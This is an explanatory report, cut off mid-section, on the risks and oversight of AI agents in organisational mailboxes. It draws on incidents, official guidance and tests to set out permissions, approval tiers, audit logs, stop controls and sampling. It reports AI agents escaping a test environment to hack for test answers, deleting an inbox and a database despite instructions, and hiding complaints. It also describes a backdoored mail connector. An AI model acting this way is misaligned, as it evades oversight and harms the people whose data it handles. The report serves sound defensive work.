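In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails that organisations had prohibited it from processing. The emails carried a sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" that other software can enforce, and the organisations had set a data loss prevention policy that barred Copilot from processing anything with that label. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory, in which the company blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot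 pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* noted that sent messages presumably include the incoming mail quoted beneath them.

Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, the UK's National Health Service flagged the problem internally, and Microsoft had not said how many organisations it affected.

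Copilot works with the permissions of the person using it, so the fault probably did not show people mail they could not already open. Copilot already had access to the confidential messages, and the filter meant to stop it from processing them failed. Supporters of least privilege would conclude that mail the AI must never process belongs in a mailbox it has no credentials for. The incident is also weak evidence against their position, because the label policy was itself a limit on access, and a vendor's coding error disabled it even though customers had configured it correctly. An error in Exchange's permission checks could likewise let an AI read mail outside a well-scoped grant.

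Labels are also weak in a shared mailbox because email from outside the organisation usually arrives without the organisation's label. Unless software labels incoming mail automatically, the policy does not cover a sensitive message until someone on staff has read and labelled it.

### The stolen Drift tokens

Drift is a website chat tool owned by the sales software firm Salesloft, and its customers connect it to their other systems. Attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens used for those connections, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 August the attackers exported large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for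 passwords and access keys. They also report that on 9 August the attackers used tokens from the Drift Email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

The attackers could reach only the Workspace accounts that customers had connected to Drift, and no others in the same organisation. This is good evidence for limiting access, because the attackers held valid credentials and had no model or reviewer to get past, so how much mail they could read depended on the scope of each token. With domain-wide delegation, the same theft could have given them access to every mailbox.

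The Drift theft is weaker evidence for short-lived credentials than it first appears. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both access tokens and refresh tokens on 20 August. An access token usually expires quickly, but a refresh token lasts longer and can be used to get new access tokens. Anyone who steals both can keep renewing their access, so an organisation should ask a supplier how long its refresh tokens last and where it stores them.

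### The package that copied outgoing mail

AI systems often reach email through connectors written by someone else. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to tools. In 2025 a developer published a connector called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of software packages, imitating one from the email delivery company Postmark. Postmark says it had no involvement, and that the developer built trust over 15 versions before adding a backdoor in version 1.0.16. The backdoor secretly added a BCC address to each outgoing email, which sent a copy to the developer's server. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms the version and the method.

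Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, found that it was a single line of code. Deleting the package from npm did not remove it from computers where it was already installed. Koi estimated that the backdoor exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations, but this relied on a guess that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads, barely more than Koi's figure for one week, so Koi's estimate is probably too high.

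Narrow mail permissions would not have stopped this, because the connector needed permission to send. An allowlist or a human reviewer checking the message before it reached the connector would have approved the visible recipients, because the BCC address appeared only afterwards. The check has to come after the last piece of third-party code has run. Nylas describes a check in its own platform that compares every recipient, including BCC addresses, with the organisation's rules before the message leaves.

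The agencies' advice on connectors would also have helped. They recommend an approved list of tools and specific versions, each from a verified source. An organisation that had kept its connector at version 1.0.15 would not have received the extra line, and one that had checked with Postmark would have learned that the package was not Postmark's. Microsoft has also tightened its default settings. According to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*, Microsoft began blocking staff from approving many applications that access Exchange mail in late 2025, which also makes shadow AI harder to connect.

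### An agent that has to read strangers' mail

Some tasks carry risk even when the agent can read and do only what they require. An agent that answers enquiries has to read text from strangers, look up information those strangers do not have, and write back to them. Together, these abilities are enough to leak information.

Suppose someone hijacks a supplier's email account and uses it to ask accounts@ which bank details the firm holds for the supplier. The agent is allowed to read the earlier correspondence and reply to that address. If its reply includes the details, every call is within its permissions, the mail server accepts them all, and the recipient passes a check against the supplier records. Permissions control which mailbox the agent can read and whom it can write to, but they do not prevent it from sending a permitted recipient information that person should not have.

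The organisation can restrict the agent further by limiting it to the current thread, withholding all bank details, and permitting only standard replies with a payment date filled in. Each step reduces the possible harm but also the range of questions the agent can answer. With all these limits in place, the agent would only read an invoice number and return a date, which a supplier portal could do without a language model. The six agencies suggest looking at such alternatives before choosing an agent. The public may ask enquiries@ about anything, so no similarly short list of answers would cover its mail, and an agent restricted enough to be safe would leave most of it to staff.

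## The case for letting AI answer routine mail under monitoring

Much of the mail in a busy enquiries@ mailbox consists of requests for opening hours, the status of an order or a copy of a form. Supporters of this position would let the AI answer such mail by itself but require a person's approval when a mistake would do more harm. Staff would monitor its work so that they could find errors and halt the AI.

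Supporters argue that approving every reply wastes reviewers' attention. Suppose the AI drafts 200 replies a day and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all takes six hours and 40 minutes. If 160 are routine and go out without approval, checking the other 40 takes an hour and 20 minutes, and the reviewer can spend longer on the difficult ones.

Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes several practitioners on how much work to delegate to agents. Breeanna Whitehead, who builds AI systems for executives, says most people either trust agents too much and clean up afterwards, or check every output and wonder why AI has added to their work. She would decide in advance which tasks to delegate fully, which to review quickly and which to leave to people. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, would let an agent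 scan messages overnight but was not sure he would let it answer customer feedback.

Routine replies also suit automation because they take few steps. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If one wrong step spoils the result and errors are independent, only 36% of 20-step tasks would succeed, compared with 86% of three-step tasks. Models have become more reliable since he said this in February, but a reply that needs one lookup still has fewer steps that could go wrong than a long negotiation.

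Some vendors make the same case. Nylas considers automatic sending suitable for order confirmations, scheduling acknowledgements and routine status replies, but not for anything that commits the company to a financial obligation, contract or legal position. Nylas sells the tools that send such mail, so it has a commercial interest in recommending automatic sending.

### Singapore's guidance on checkpoints

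The main official statement of this approach comes from Singapore. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, announced the guidance in Davos on 22 January. The current text, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May, with an update in June. IMDA is the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency that wrote it. The framework accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, and asks organisations to define checkpoints where a person must approve. It suggests four kinds:

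- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or doing something that may create liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, making payments or sending communications
- unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its work
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

The phrase "sending communications" is a difficulty for anyone who wants an agent to answer mail on its own. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), which applies the framework to the OpenClaw agent, also lists external communications on the organisation's behalf among the actions that need human review. A strict reading of this guidance supports human approval of every reply to the public.

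IMDA's guidance can also be read more loosely, because it presents the four kinds as examples, tells organisations to weigh the severity of a mistake as well as its reversibility, and elsewhere discusses customer service agents that deal with the public directly. For example, an acknowledgement with the wrong reference number cannot be recalled, but it does little harm. This reading seems reasonable, though an organisation that adopts it is judging for itself which emails are harmless and should record its reasons.

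IMDA also wants organisations to audit the people who approve the agent's work. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, how long they take, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from the others'. Response times help to show whether a high approval rate reflects good drafts or rubber-stamping, because nobody can check a long reply against an invoice in four seconds. IMDA adds that reviewers need training in how agents typically fail and enough knowledge of the subject to judge the work.

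### Action tiers for a mailbox

In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, an automation firm based in Singapore, scored each type of IT support ticket on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

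The case study gives no error rates. Support tickets are also easier to automate than email, because the employee who raised the ticket confirms the agent's proposed solution or pushes back, and staff can reverse everything the agent does on its own. Someone who writes to enquiries@ has not agreed to check the agent's work, and staff cannot take back a reply once it has been sent.

The same kind of scoring could produce these action tiers for a shared mailbox:

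| Tier | Examples | Likely harm | Can staff undo it? | Oversight rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Label a message; assign it to a colleague; archive a newsletter | Usually small, but an important message may go unseen | Yes, if they notice | The agent acts; staff check a sample |
| Automatic after a delay | Acknowledge receipt; give opening hours; report an order's status | A customer receives a wrong but minor answer | Only before release | Software holds the reply; alerts can stop it; staff check a sample |
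| Approval | Promise a payment date; answer a complaint; forward a thread outside the organisation | Money, a broken promise or a disclosure | Rarely in full | A named person approves the exact action |
| Staff only | Change a supplier's bank details; create a forwarding rule; permanently delete mail | Large, or repeated with every later message | Often not | The agent has no credentials for it |

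The table does not specify who decides that a message is routine. The main objection from people who want a human to approve every reply is that a model making this decision alone could mistake a complaint for an order query and send the customer an automatic answer.

Ordinary software can reduce this risk. It might allow an automatic reply only when the sender is a known customer, the message has no attachment and the answer fits one of a dozen approved templates, and hold everything else for a person. The model could still refer a message that meets these rules to a person, but it could not release one that the rules had stopped. Some mistakes would remain, since a polite complaint worded as a question about an order would pass every test.

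### Widening autonomy in stages

Nylas recommends that the agent only write drafts for at least 14 days. If it would have sent a wrong message even once in that time, it is not ready. The team then runs the whole sending process on at least 100 real messages with the final step disabled, and compares the results with what a person would have approved. On its first day of sending, the agent sends no more than five messages an hour.

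This is cautious advice from a company that sells automatic sending, but 100 messages are too few to show much. An agent that gets one reply in 100 wrong has a 37% chance of getting 100 in a row right.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced AI coding assistants in stages. According to IMDA, it began with its own employees, on low-risk systems, and without connectors to outside tools. During that phase, it built central logging and tested the controls it would need before giving the assistants to other agencies. A team running enquiries@ could likewise start with one type of question from existing customers, during office hours. An AI that answers questions about opening hours well may still handle refunds badly, so each new type of reply should go through its own draft-only period.

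Organisations should withdraw autonomy again after some events. IMDA recommends that they list in advance what triggers a review, including a new model, a change to the agent's tools, a change in the business, worse performance and new regulation. It suggests a full review for model updates and changes in autonomy, and a lighter one for minor changes to the agent's instructions. Even a small change to an email agent's instructions can alter every reply, so the team should at least rerun a fixed set of test messages.

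After a serious wrong reply or a new returns policy, the team should put the affected type of mail back to draft-only until someone has checked it. Any team member should be able to do this at once, but only the accountable owner should be able to widen the agent's autonomy. An organisation that buys its agent also needs the vendor to announce model updates, because an update is one of the most important reasons to go back to draft-only.

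### What the audit log holds

When an agent works without approval, the audit log may be the only way to find out why a customer received a particular answer. At Mobile World Congress, Ahmed reported, the researcher Kate Crawford called for an end-to-end audit that shows what went wrong and who is responsible. For a mailbox, each entry should hold:

- the incoming message's identifier and the time
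- the records and earlier messages that the agent read
- the versions of the model and its instructions
- the category and tier, and the action the agent proposed
- each check that the action passed or failed
- the final text, recipients and attachments
- the approver, if there was one, and the outcome.

Nylas also recommends logging every decision not to send, since a blocked message is often more informative than a sent one. The model's stated reasons are less useful because, as IMDA warns, they may not faithfully explain what it did. The log should therefore record the actual tool calls, with any explanation included only as commentary. Because the log will contain customers' personal data, how long to keep it depends on legal duties as well as the team's needs.

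The agent must have no write access to the log. A faulty agent could overwrite the entries that show its fault, and a hostile email could instruct an agent to delete the evidence. Agents have also got past limits without an attacker's help. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in July that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to a test. That was a cybersecurity exercise, which is very different from answering enquiries, but it is a good reason to keep safety controls where an agent cannot change them.

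IMDA therefore recommends running the logging, the stop control and the limits on outgoing connections on separate infrastructure that the agent cannot access or change. The service that carries out the agent's requests can write the log entries and send them to storage, using credentials that let it add entries but not edit or delete them.

Default settings may not achieve this. OpenClaw writes its log to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. Nylas's sample code appends each entry to an ordinary file, which another program with the same rights could erase.

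### Alerts, delays and the stop control

Nobody reads a log of several hundred actions a day, so software has to flag the unusual ones. Three alerts matter most for a mailbox. The first is for unusual volume, such as 20 replies in an hour from an agent that normally sends 40 a day. The second is for mail to an address that was not in the original thread. The third is for unusual forwarding, especially a new rule that sends mail outside the organisation. That alert should go off no matter who created the rule, because an intruder in a colleague's account could create one too.

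The team needs to agree beforehand how to respond to each alert. IMDA suggests leaving low-priority alerts for a scheduled review and halting the agent for serious ones until a person has assessed them. The agent should halt for a new external forwarding rule, for example, but probably not for a busy morning after a product recall.

Some faults need a limit as well as an alert. Nylas points out that a mail system may send two notifications for the same incoming message, which could lead the agent to answer it twice. It recommends computing a key from the message's identifier. If the agent tries to send the same reply again, the service matches the key and returns the first result. A limit on replies per thread would also stop the agent and a customer's auto-reply from answering each other indefinitely.

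Delayed sending gives these controls time to work. The sending service could hold each automatic reply for 15 minutes in a folder that staff can see, then send it unless a staff member or an automatic control has cancelled it. A second message from the customer should also cancel it. A customer who wants to know the opening hours will hardly notice the wait. Overnight, though, the automatic alerts are the only check. Holding overnight replies until nine o'clock would let staff look at them, but customers would lose the quick night-time answers that may have been the reason for using an agent.

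The stop control should be a switch outside the agent. In Nylas's design, the software checks a single setting before every send, and anyone on the team can change it without reinstalling anything. Nylas says this can stop sending in under 10 seconds. Removing the agent's permissions in Exchange instead can take up to two hours. But Nylas's switch blocks only sending, so an agent that also labels and archives mail needs one that stops those actions too, along with any replies still waiting for release.

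### The OpenClaw deletion

Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted her email in February after losing her instruction to wait. The case is mainly a lesson about testing agents and stopping them. Press reports rely on her own posts and disagree about the damage. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted her entire inbox, Windows Central reported "a huge chunk" of it, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that it "attempted to delete" emails.

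Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the mailbox was personal. Yue, the director, twice ordered the agent to stop, in different words, before she ended its processes by hand. Other users later told her that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the single word "stop". If they were right, a working stop control existed and an expert did not think of it in an emergency. Staff who share a mailbox should therefore practise stopping the agent. Someone should use the stop control without warning on an ordinary day, while replies are waiting, and confirm that the agent sends or moves nothing more.

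Yue had first tested the agent on a small inbox and had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. The later failure seems to have depended on the size of the mailbox, so her test could not have revealed it. A trial therefore has to match the real mailbox in volume and thread length. IMDA recommends checking that the approval step still works during a long task. For example, a tester can ask the agent to "clean up the folder" and confirm that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything.

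Yue's case involved no attacker. Cyera, a company that sells AI security software, counts 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage without an attacker.

### How many messages to check

When the agent answers mail alone, staff check a random sample of sent messages instead of approving each one. They compare each sampled reply with the message it answered and the relevant records, and count the errors. If they find none, they can use simple arithmetic to work out how high the true error rate could still be.

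Suppose the agent gets a proportion *p* of its replies wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen replies are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a bound with 95% confidence, find the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 300 clean messages, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. As a check, 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is 0.049, just under 5%.

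| Clean messages checked | Error rate is probably below | Possible errors in 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | up to 100 |
| 100 | 3% | up to 30 |
| 300 | 1% | up to 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 3 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound. One error in 300 messages raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the team would need a total of about 475 messages with only that one error to bring it back to 1%.

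This calculation holds only if the checker recognises every error. If checkers notice only half, 300 apparently clean messages support an upper bound of 2% on the error rate. The sample must also be random, because a manager who opens only the latest few replies each Friday will miss those sent on Monday mornings. A sample of all replies also provides little information about rare types. If only ten of the 300 concerned refunds, up to about a quarter of refund replies could be wrong, so riskier types of mail need their own samples.

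Checking a sample of 300 messages at two minutes each takes ten hours, whether the mailbox sends 1,000 replies a month or 50,000, so sampling suits large mailboxes best. A mailbox that sends 20 replies a day needs 15 working days to produce 300, and a team that checks them all is still reading every reply, but after it has been sent. The team also has to start a new sample when the vendor changes the model, because the old sample came from the previous model.

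### Mail that draws no complaint

Sorting errors are the hardest problem for this position. If the agent wrongly archives a customer's message, the customer gets no reply and may assume that the organisation is slow or rude. Staff never see the message, so neither side reports a fault.

Suppose enquiries@ receives 1,000 messages a week, and the agent answers 600, passes 150 to staff and archives 250 as needing no action. If 2% of the archived messages did need a reply, five messages that need a reply go unanswered each week. Staff would not find these by checking sent mail, so they also need separate random samples of the archived messages and of those the agent ranked low. They need to sample more often than monthly, because a monthly sample can find a complaint weeks after its deadline.

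*Measure Before You Train* (2026) tested ways of sorting one person's multilingual inbox. It found that the message types already stored by the working system were worse than having no classifier, which nobody had noticed until someone counted. A conventional text classifier did significantly better. The test also counted how many of 68 messages that needed a reply or other action each system ignored. It covered only one inbox, whose owner had every reason to notice bad sorting. Such errors could be harder to notice in a shared mailbox, where each colleague may assume that someone else has dealt with a missing message.

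Reviewers can miss a pattern even when they check a good sample of an agent's decisions. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) describes an inbox test in which an agent has a reason to hide billing complaints. Each decision to archive a complaint looks defensible until someone examines the whole inbox.

A similar problem arises when a model chooses whose request comes first. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) asked five language models to act as a professor who receives emailed requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV. In a pilot, each model received one request at a time and approved every one, regardless of the sender's country. The researchers then made the models choose between two people who differed only in country. They paired each of 32 Global North countries with each of 80 Global South countries, in both orders, for three kinds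 of request and four academic ranks, which made 307,200 prompts across the five models.

| Model | Chose the Global South requester |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% |

The three large models mostly favoured people from poorer countries, and their preference for the Global South was weak or absent when both countries had the same income. The two small models, which can run on a laptop, favoured the Global North whatever the income. Across all the models, listing the Global South requester first multiplied the odds of choosing that person by 4.5. Llama chose whoever came first in 75% of cases. Claude refused to choose in 3.3% of prompts, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality would be discriminatory.

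Real mailboxes seldom force a choice between two requests that differ only in nationality, as the experiment did. AlDahoul and colleagues also used a single English prompt for each kind of request, and newer models may choose differently. The results still matter for monitoring, because a reviewer who samples one message at a time sees what the pilot showed, a model that treats everyone well. The preference appears only when requests compete, as they do when an agent decides which 20 of 100 messages staff should read today.

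A team can test for this by giving the agent the same messages several times, changing only the senders' names and countries or the order of the list, and checking whether the ranking changes. It can also use ordinary software instead of the model to order the queue by arrival time and deadline, and to produce a daily list of everyone outside the organisation who has waited more than two days for an answer. That list should include people whose messages the agent has archived. It would be long, because many archived messages need no reply, and someone would have to read it.

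## The case for keeping AI out of sensitive mailboxes

Monitoring catches many errors only after they have caused harm, and in some mailboxes that is too late. Supporters of this position might let an agent answer questions about opening hours in enquiries@, but they would keep agents out of mailboxes for grievances, legal disputes or child protection until the organisation had evidence that an agent could handle them safely.

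### What the six agencies advise

The main official support for this view is guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies published in May 2026. The agencies sort the risks of AI agents into five classes. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data.

| Class of risk | The agencies' example | What could happen in a mailbox |
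|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An email assistant has write access to any inbox | An agent meant for hr@ alters or deletes legal mail |
| Design and configuration | An agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can use an out-of-date approval | A colleague leaves the HR team, but the agent still answers their questions about staff |
| Behaviour | Someone asks an agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both | An agent told to keep the inbox tidy archives a grievance |
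| Structural | One agent's invented output becomes another agent's fact | One agent marks a complaint as closed, and a second deletes closed cases |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment, and nobody can tell which caused the error | The log shows a wrong reply but not where the mistake began |

The agencies invented these scenarios and give no figures on how often agents fail, so their advice rests on expert judgement more than on measurement. But ICAEW, the accountancy body, describes a real failure in which an agent deleted a database at the car rental software company PocketOS in nine seconds while the founder watched, unable to stop it. The agent's later output quoted the rule it had broken, which prohibited destructive commands.

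According to the agencies, a system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval. This is hard to achieve in a mailbox for abuse reports, where sorting is itself a high-stakes action, because an agent that labels a report as routine has in effect decided that nobody needs to look at it.

The guidance covers agents, which the agencies distinguish from systems that only generate material for a person to use. An assistant that summarises a grievance still sends a copy of it to the AI provider, so an organisation has to decide separately whether to allow assistants in these mailboxes. Organisations that use Outlook should decide early, because Copilot Chat works in any shared mailbox that a licensed user can open.

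### Six kinds of sensitive mailbox

Human resources mail contains salaries, sickness records and grievances. Even a leak within the organisation can do great harm, because the wrong reader may be the employee's manager or a close colleague. Wrong answers are also harmful. An employee who receives the wrong notice period from hr@ may rely on it when resigning and later use the email as evidence in a dispute.

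In many countries, clients can keep correspondence with their lawyers out of court, but they may lose that protection if they send it to the other side. If an agent files a claim letter as junk, the firm may miss the deadline to respond. Negotiations are also at risk. Outlook Business reports that Vembu of Zoho learned of a rival's offer and its price from a startup founder's email, then received a second email from the founder's "browser AI agent" apologising for the disclosure.

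A whistleblowing mailbox has to protect the identity of whoever sends a report. If only three people knew the facts, the details can identify the sender even after the name is removed. An AI agent creates further copies of the report, one with the AI provider and another in the audit log that staff need for monitoring. Each copy gives more administrators, possibly including the person the report is about, a chance to work out who wrote it.

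Health emails often mix routine and urgent matters. A patient might ask a clinic's reception to move an appointment and mention chest pain in the last line. If an AI agent labels the message as a booking request, staff may not read it until the next day. Leaks are also harder to remedy than a stolen password, because a patient cannot change a diagnosis.

Safeguarding means protecting children and vulnerable adults from abuse. Even a correct reply can be dangerous in a safeguarding mailbox. If an abuser can read the victim's email, an automatic acknowledgement reveals that the victim has asked for help. People also report abuse indirectly, so a message about a child who is "always tired" may look unimportant.

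Payments mail attracts fraud because a criminal who persuades the firm to change a supplier's bank details receives the next payment, and the bank may be unable to recover it. Some companies nevertheless use agents for finance work. *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes five agents at SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company, that do jobs such as billing and collections and involve a person only when the work needs judgement or approval. SpaceXSI sells Grok Bot, so the account is partly advertising. The jobs also mostly concern money coming in. A mistake there may delay income or annoy a customer, while a mistake with outgoing payments can send money to a thief.

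The main weakness of keeping AI out of certain mailboxes is that people don't always write to the right one. A parent may report abuse to enquiries@, where an AI agent is working. An organisation can publish the safeguarding address prominently and use ordinary software to hold any message containing certain words until a person reads it. Staff would spend some time reading harmless messages, of which the filter would stop many, and it would still miss a message that uses none of those words, such as one saying a child is "always tired".

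### Doing the work without AI

Before choosing an agent for repetitive tasks, the agencies advise organisations to consider other solutions, including reducing or eliminating low-value processes. A team can start by counting the questions it receives over a few weeks. If a third of the emails to hr@ are about how to book leave, the instructions are probably hard to find, and an agent would keep answering the same question without fixing that problem.

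| Alternative | Example | What it can replace | What it leaves to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer public information | Put payment dates and required invoice details on the supplier page | The enquiry itself | Unusual cases, and people who don't look |
| Web form | Ask for the invoice number and the type of query | Sorting, and emails asking for missing details | Wrong choices, and people who still send email |
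| Fixed routing rule | Send every "change of bank details" form to two named people | Forwarding by hand | Mail that fits no rule |
| Template | Keep an approved answer on parental leave | Drafting | Choosing the right template and checking that it fits |
| Removing the task | Stop copying hr@ into every rota change | Reading and filing | Nothing, if nobody needed the copy |

These tools are cheap and predictable, and the wording of an email cannot make them leak a file. They work best when senders ask the same few things. A frightened person may abandon a form with ten required fields, so a form for abuse reports should accept a single line of text.

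Keeping AI out of a sensitive mailbox also has a disadvantage, because urgent reports may wait longer for a response. A report that arrives at two in the morning will wait until someone opens the mailbox, when an agent might have alerted a colleague on call. A form can do part of this without AI if it includes a question about whether anyone is in immediate danger. When the answer is yes, the form can show the emergency number and alert that colleague.

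### When staff connect their own AI

Critics reply that a ban will not keep AI out of the mailbox, because staff under pressure will use their own tools and hide it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide, in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use. It also cites a modelling study that found prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline approach. The survey shows that many employees ignore the rules, but not that bans make them do so. A ban on AI in one mailbox also leaves staff free to use approved tools elsewhere, which should weaken the temptation to use unapproved ones.

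Unapproved AI tools do cause harm. *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026) reports that someone working at a bank put customer data into an AI app the bank had not approved. The bank says it contacted the app's supplier in time to keep the data out of model training. *섀도AI가 부른 싱가포르 첫 AI 유출 사고* (송, 2026) reports that an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a snack maker in Singapore, used a personal AI tool to write a script for sending marketing email. A missing bracket in the script exposed 95,364 customers' addresses. The tool needed no mailbox access, so a ban on mailbox connections would not have prevented the leak, but a colleague's review of the script or a test on ten addresses might have.

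Senior people also connect personal agents to work systems. In October 2026 the technology founder Shane Mac disclosed that his Grok Bot had posted his bank balances and a detailed list of his spending in his company's executive Slack channel. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the bot posted under his name. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer, while InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) attributes it to confusion between chat names. Either way, the agent could reach both the private data and the work channel. If an HR manager's personal agent had access to hr@, a similar mistake could expose salaries to the whole company.

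### Detecting agents on laptops

Canale and Soulis built a free program called Agent Detector, which scans Windows laptops every hour. They argue that behaviour alone cannot identify an agent, because a program that connects to a remote service and runs commands could be an agent or an ordinary script that contacts something other than an AI model. They call two such programs behavioural twins. Their detector therefore checks whether a program contacts any of 184 addresses for AI models, and combines this with signs such as installed software, settings and past use. It shows the user a notice that they have to acknowledge, but does not read content or block anything.

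Agent Detector was tested five times on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads. Two simpler rules based only on behaviour wrongly flagged every harmless twin. Agent Detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most runs, but it caught agents that worked on and off in only about one scan in three. If hourly scans were independent, eight of them would still have a 96% chance of catching such an agent at least once. The test was too small to show how the detector would perform across a real organisation.

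Canale and Soulis also model how unapproved tools multiply when agents create new scripts and automations. Suppose a fifth of these tools can create others, each at an average of one every two months. Their number then grows by 10% a month, and the organisation has to retire more than that to stop exponential growth. Nobody has measured the real rates, but the model explains why they put detection first, since an organisation cannot deliberately retire a tool it has not found.

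### Finding and blocking connections to mail

Agent Detector cannot detect agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud, as many email connectors do. To find those, an administrator has to check the consent records. Entra lists the applications that staff have approved and the permissions each one holds, and Google Workspace has a similar list. In Microsoft's system, the approval for a shared mailbox is usually recorded under the person who gave it, so a search for hr@ may find nothing. The administrator needs to check the approvals given by everyone who can open the mailbox.

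The administrator can block new connections by stopping staff from approving apps themselves, and can give them a way to request an app instead. Microsoft's tighter default settings already do some of this. Existing approvals stay in force when the policy changes, so the administrator has to revoke them. The administrator also needs to block automatic forwarding to private addresses, because it lets staff use any AI tool on work mail without connecting the tool to the work account.

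Some agents leave no consent record because they sign in as the user. xAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes bots that have their own computer, sign in to the tools people already use and work across inboxes. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* reports that, at launch, the company had not published documentation on the bots' delegated credentials, action logs or approval policies. An organisation can keep such bots out by allowing sign-in only from company-managed devices. An AI browser extension on a managed laptop would pass that check, so administrators should control extensions separately.

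US banks face the same problem with their customers. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that banks have detected personal agents inside accounts. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026), banks are blocking outside agents, even when customers have given them their login details, while exploring controlled access. An employer could similarly close its hr@ mailbox to agents while testing an approved tool on less sensitive mail, so that staff have a legitimate way to get help.

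Keeping AI out of a sensitive mailbox removes the risks that come from the organisation's own agent. If the agent cannot access the mailbox, a hostile email sent there cannot steer it, and no reviewer has to catch its mistakes. Human error and unapproved tools remain, because no technical control stops someone from copying a grievance into a chatbot on their own phone. The organisation would have to deal with both even if it allowed an agent.

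### Evidence that could open a mailbox

For a mailbox that receives urgent reports, the most important figure is how many serious messages the agent misses. By the arithmetic used for sampling sent mail, handling 300 serious messages without a miss would suggest a miss rate below 1%. A safeguarding mailbox that receives five reports a week would need 60 weeks to collect that many. Several schools or clinics could get there faster by pooling their results. Invented test messages would also help, but they may not read like messages from frightened people.

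The organisation should also measure how often its staff miss serious messages. If they miss 3% and an agent misses 1%, the agent could make the mailbox safer, and continuing to exclude it would be hard to defend. The organisation can test the agent on closed cases in a system it controls, without giving the agent permission to send or delete messages. The test should include hostile messages. It should also repeat the same cases in different words, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of current security tests.

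If the results are good, the agencies' advice on gradual deployment suggests starting with very little autonomy. The first agent might only add a "read first" flag, while staff still read every message. The team would then compare how long flagged and unflagged messages wait, since a serious message without a flag could be left until last.

Clinic bookings and supplier queries are likely to qualify for automation first, because there are enough of them to test an agent properly and to make automation worthwhile. A whistleblowing mailbox may receive only a few reports a year, so an agent would save almost no time there, and the organisation could never collect enough messages to show that the agent was safe.

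## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Approving every message prevents harm only if reviewers notice which drafts are wrong. Suppose a share *e* of the AI's drafts contains an error, and reviewers catch a share *d* of those. The share of replies that goes out wrong is then

*e* × (1 − *d*)

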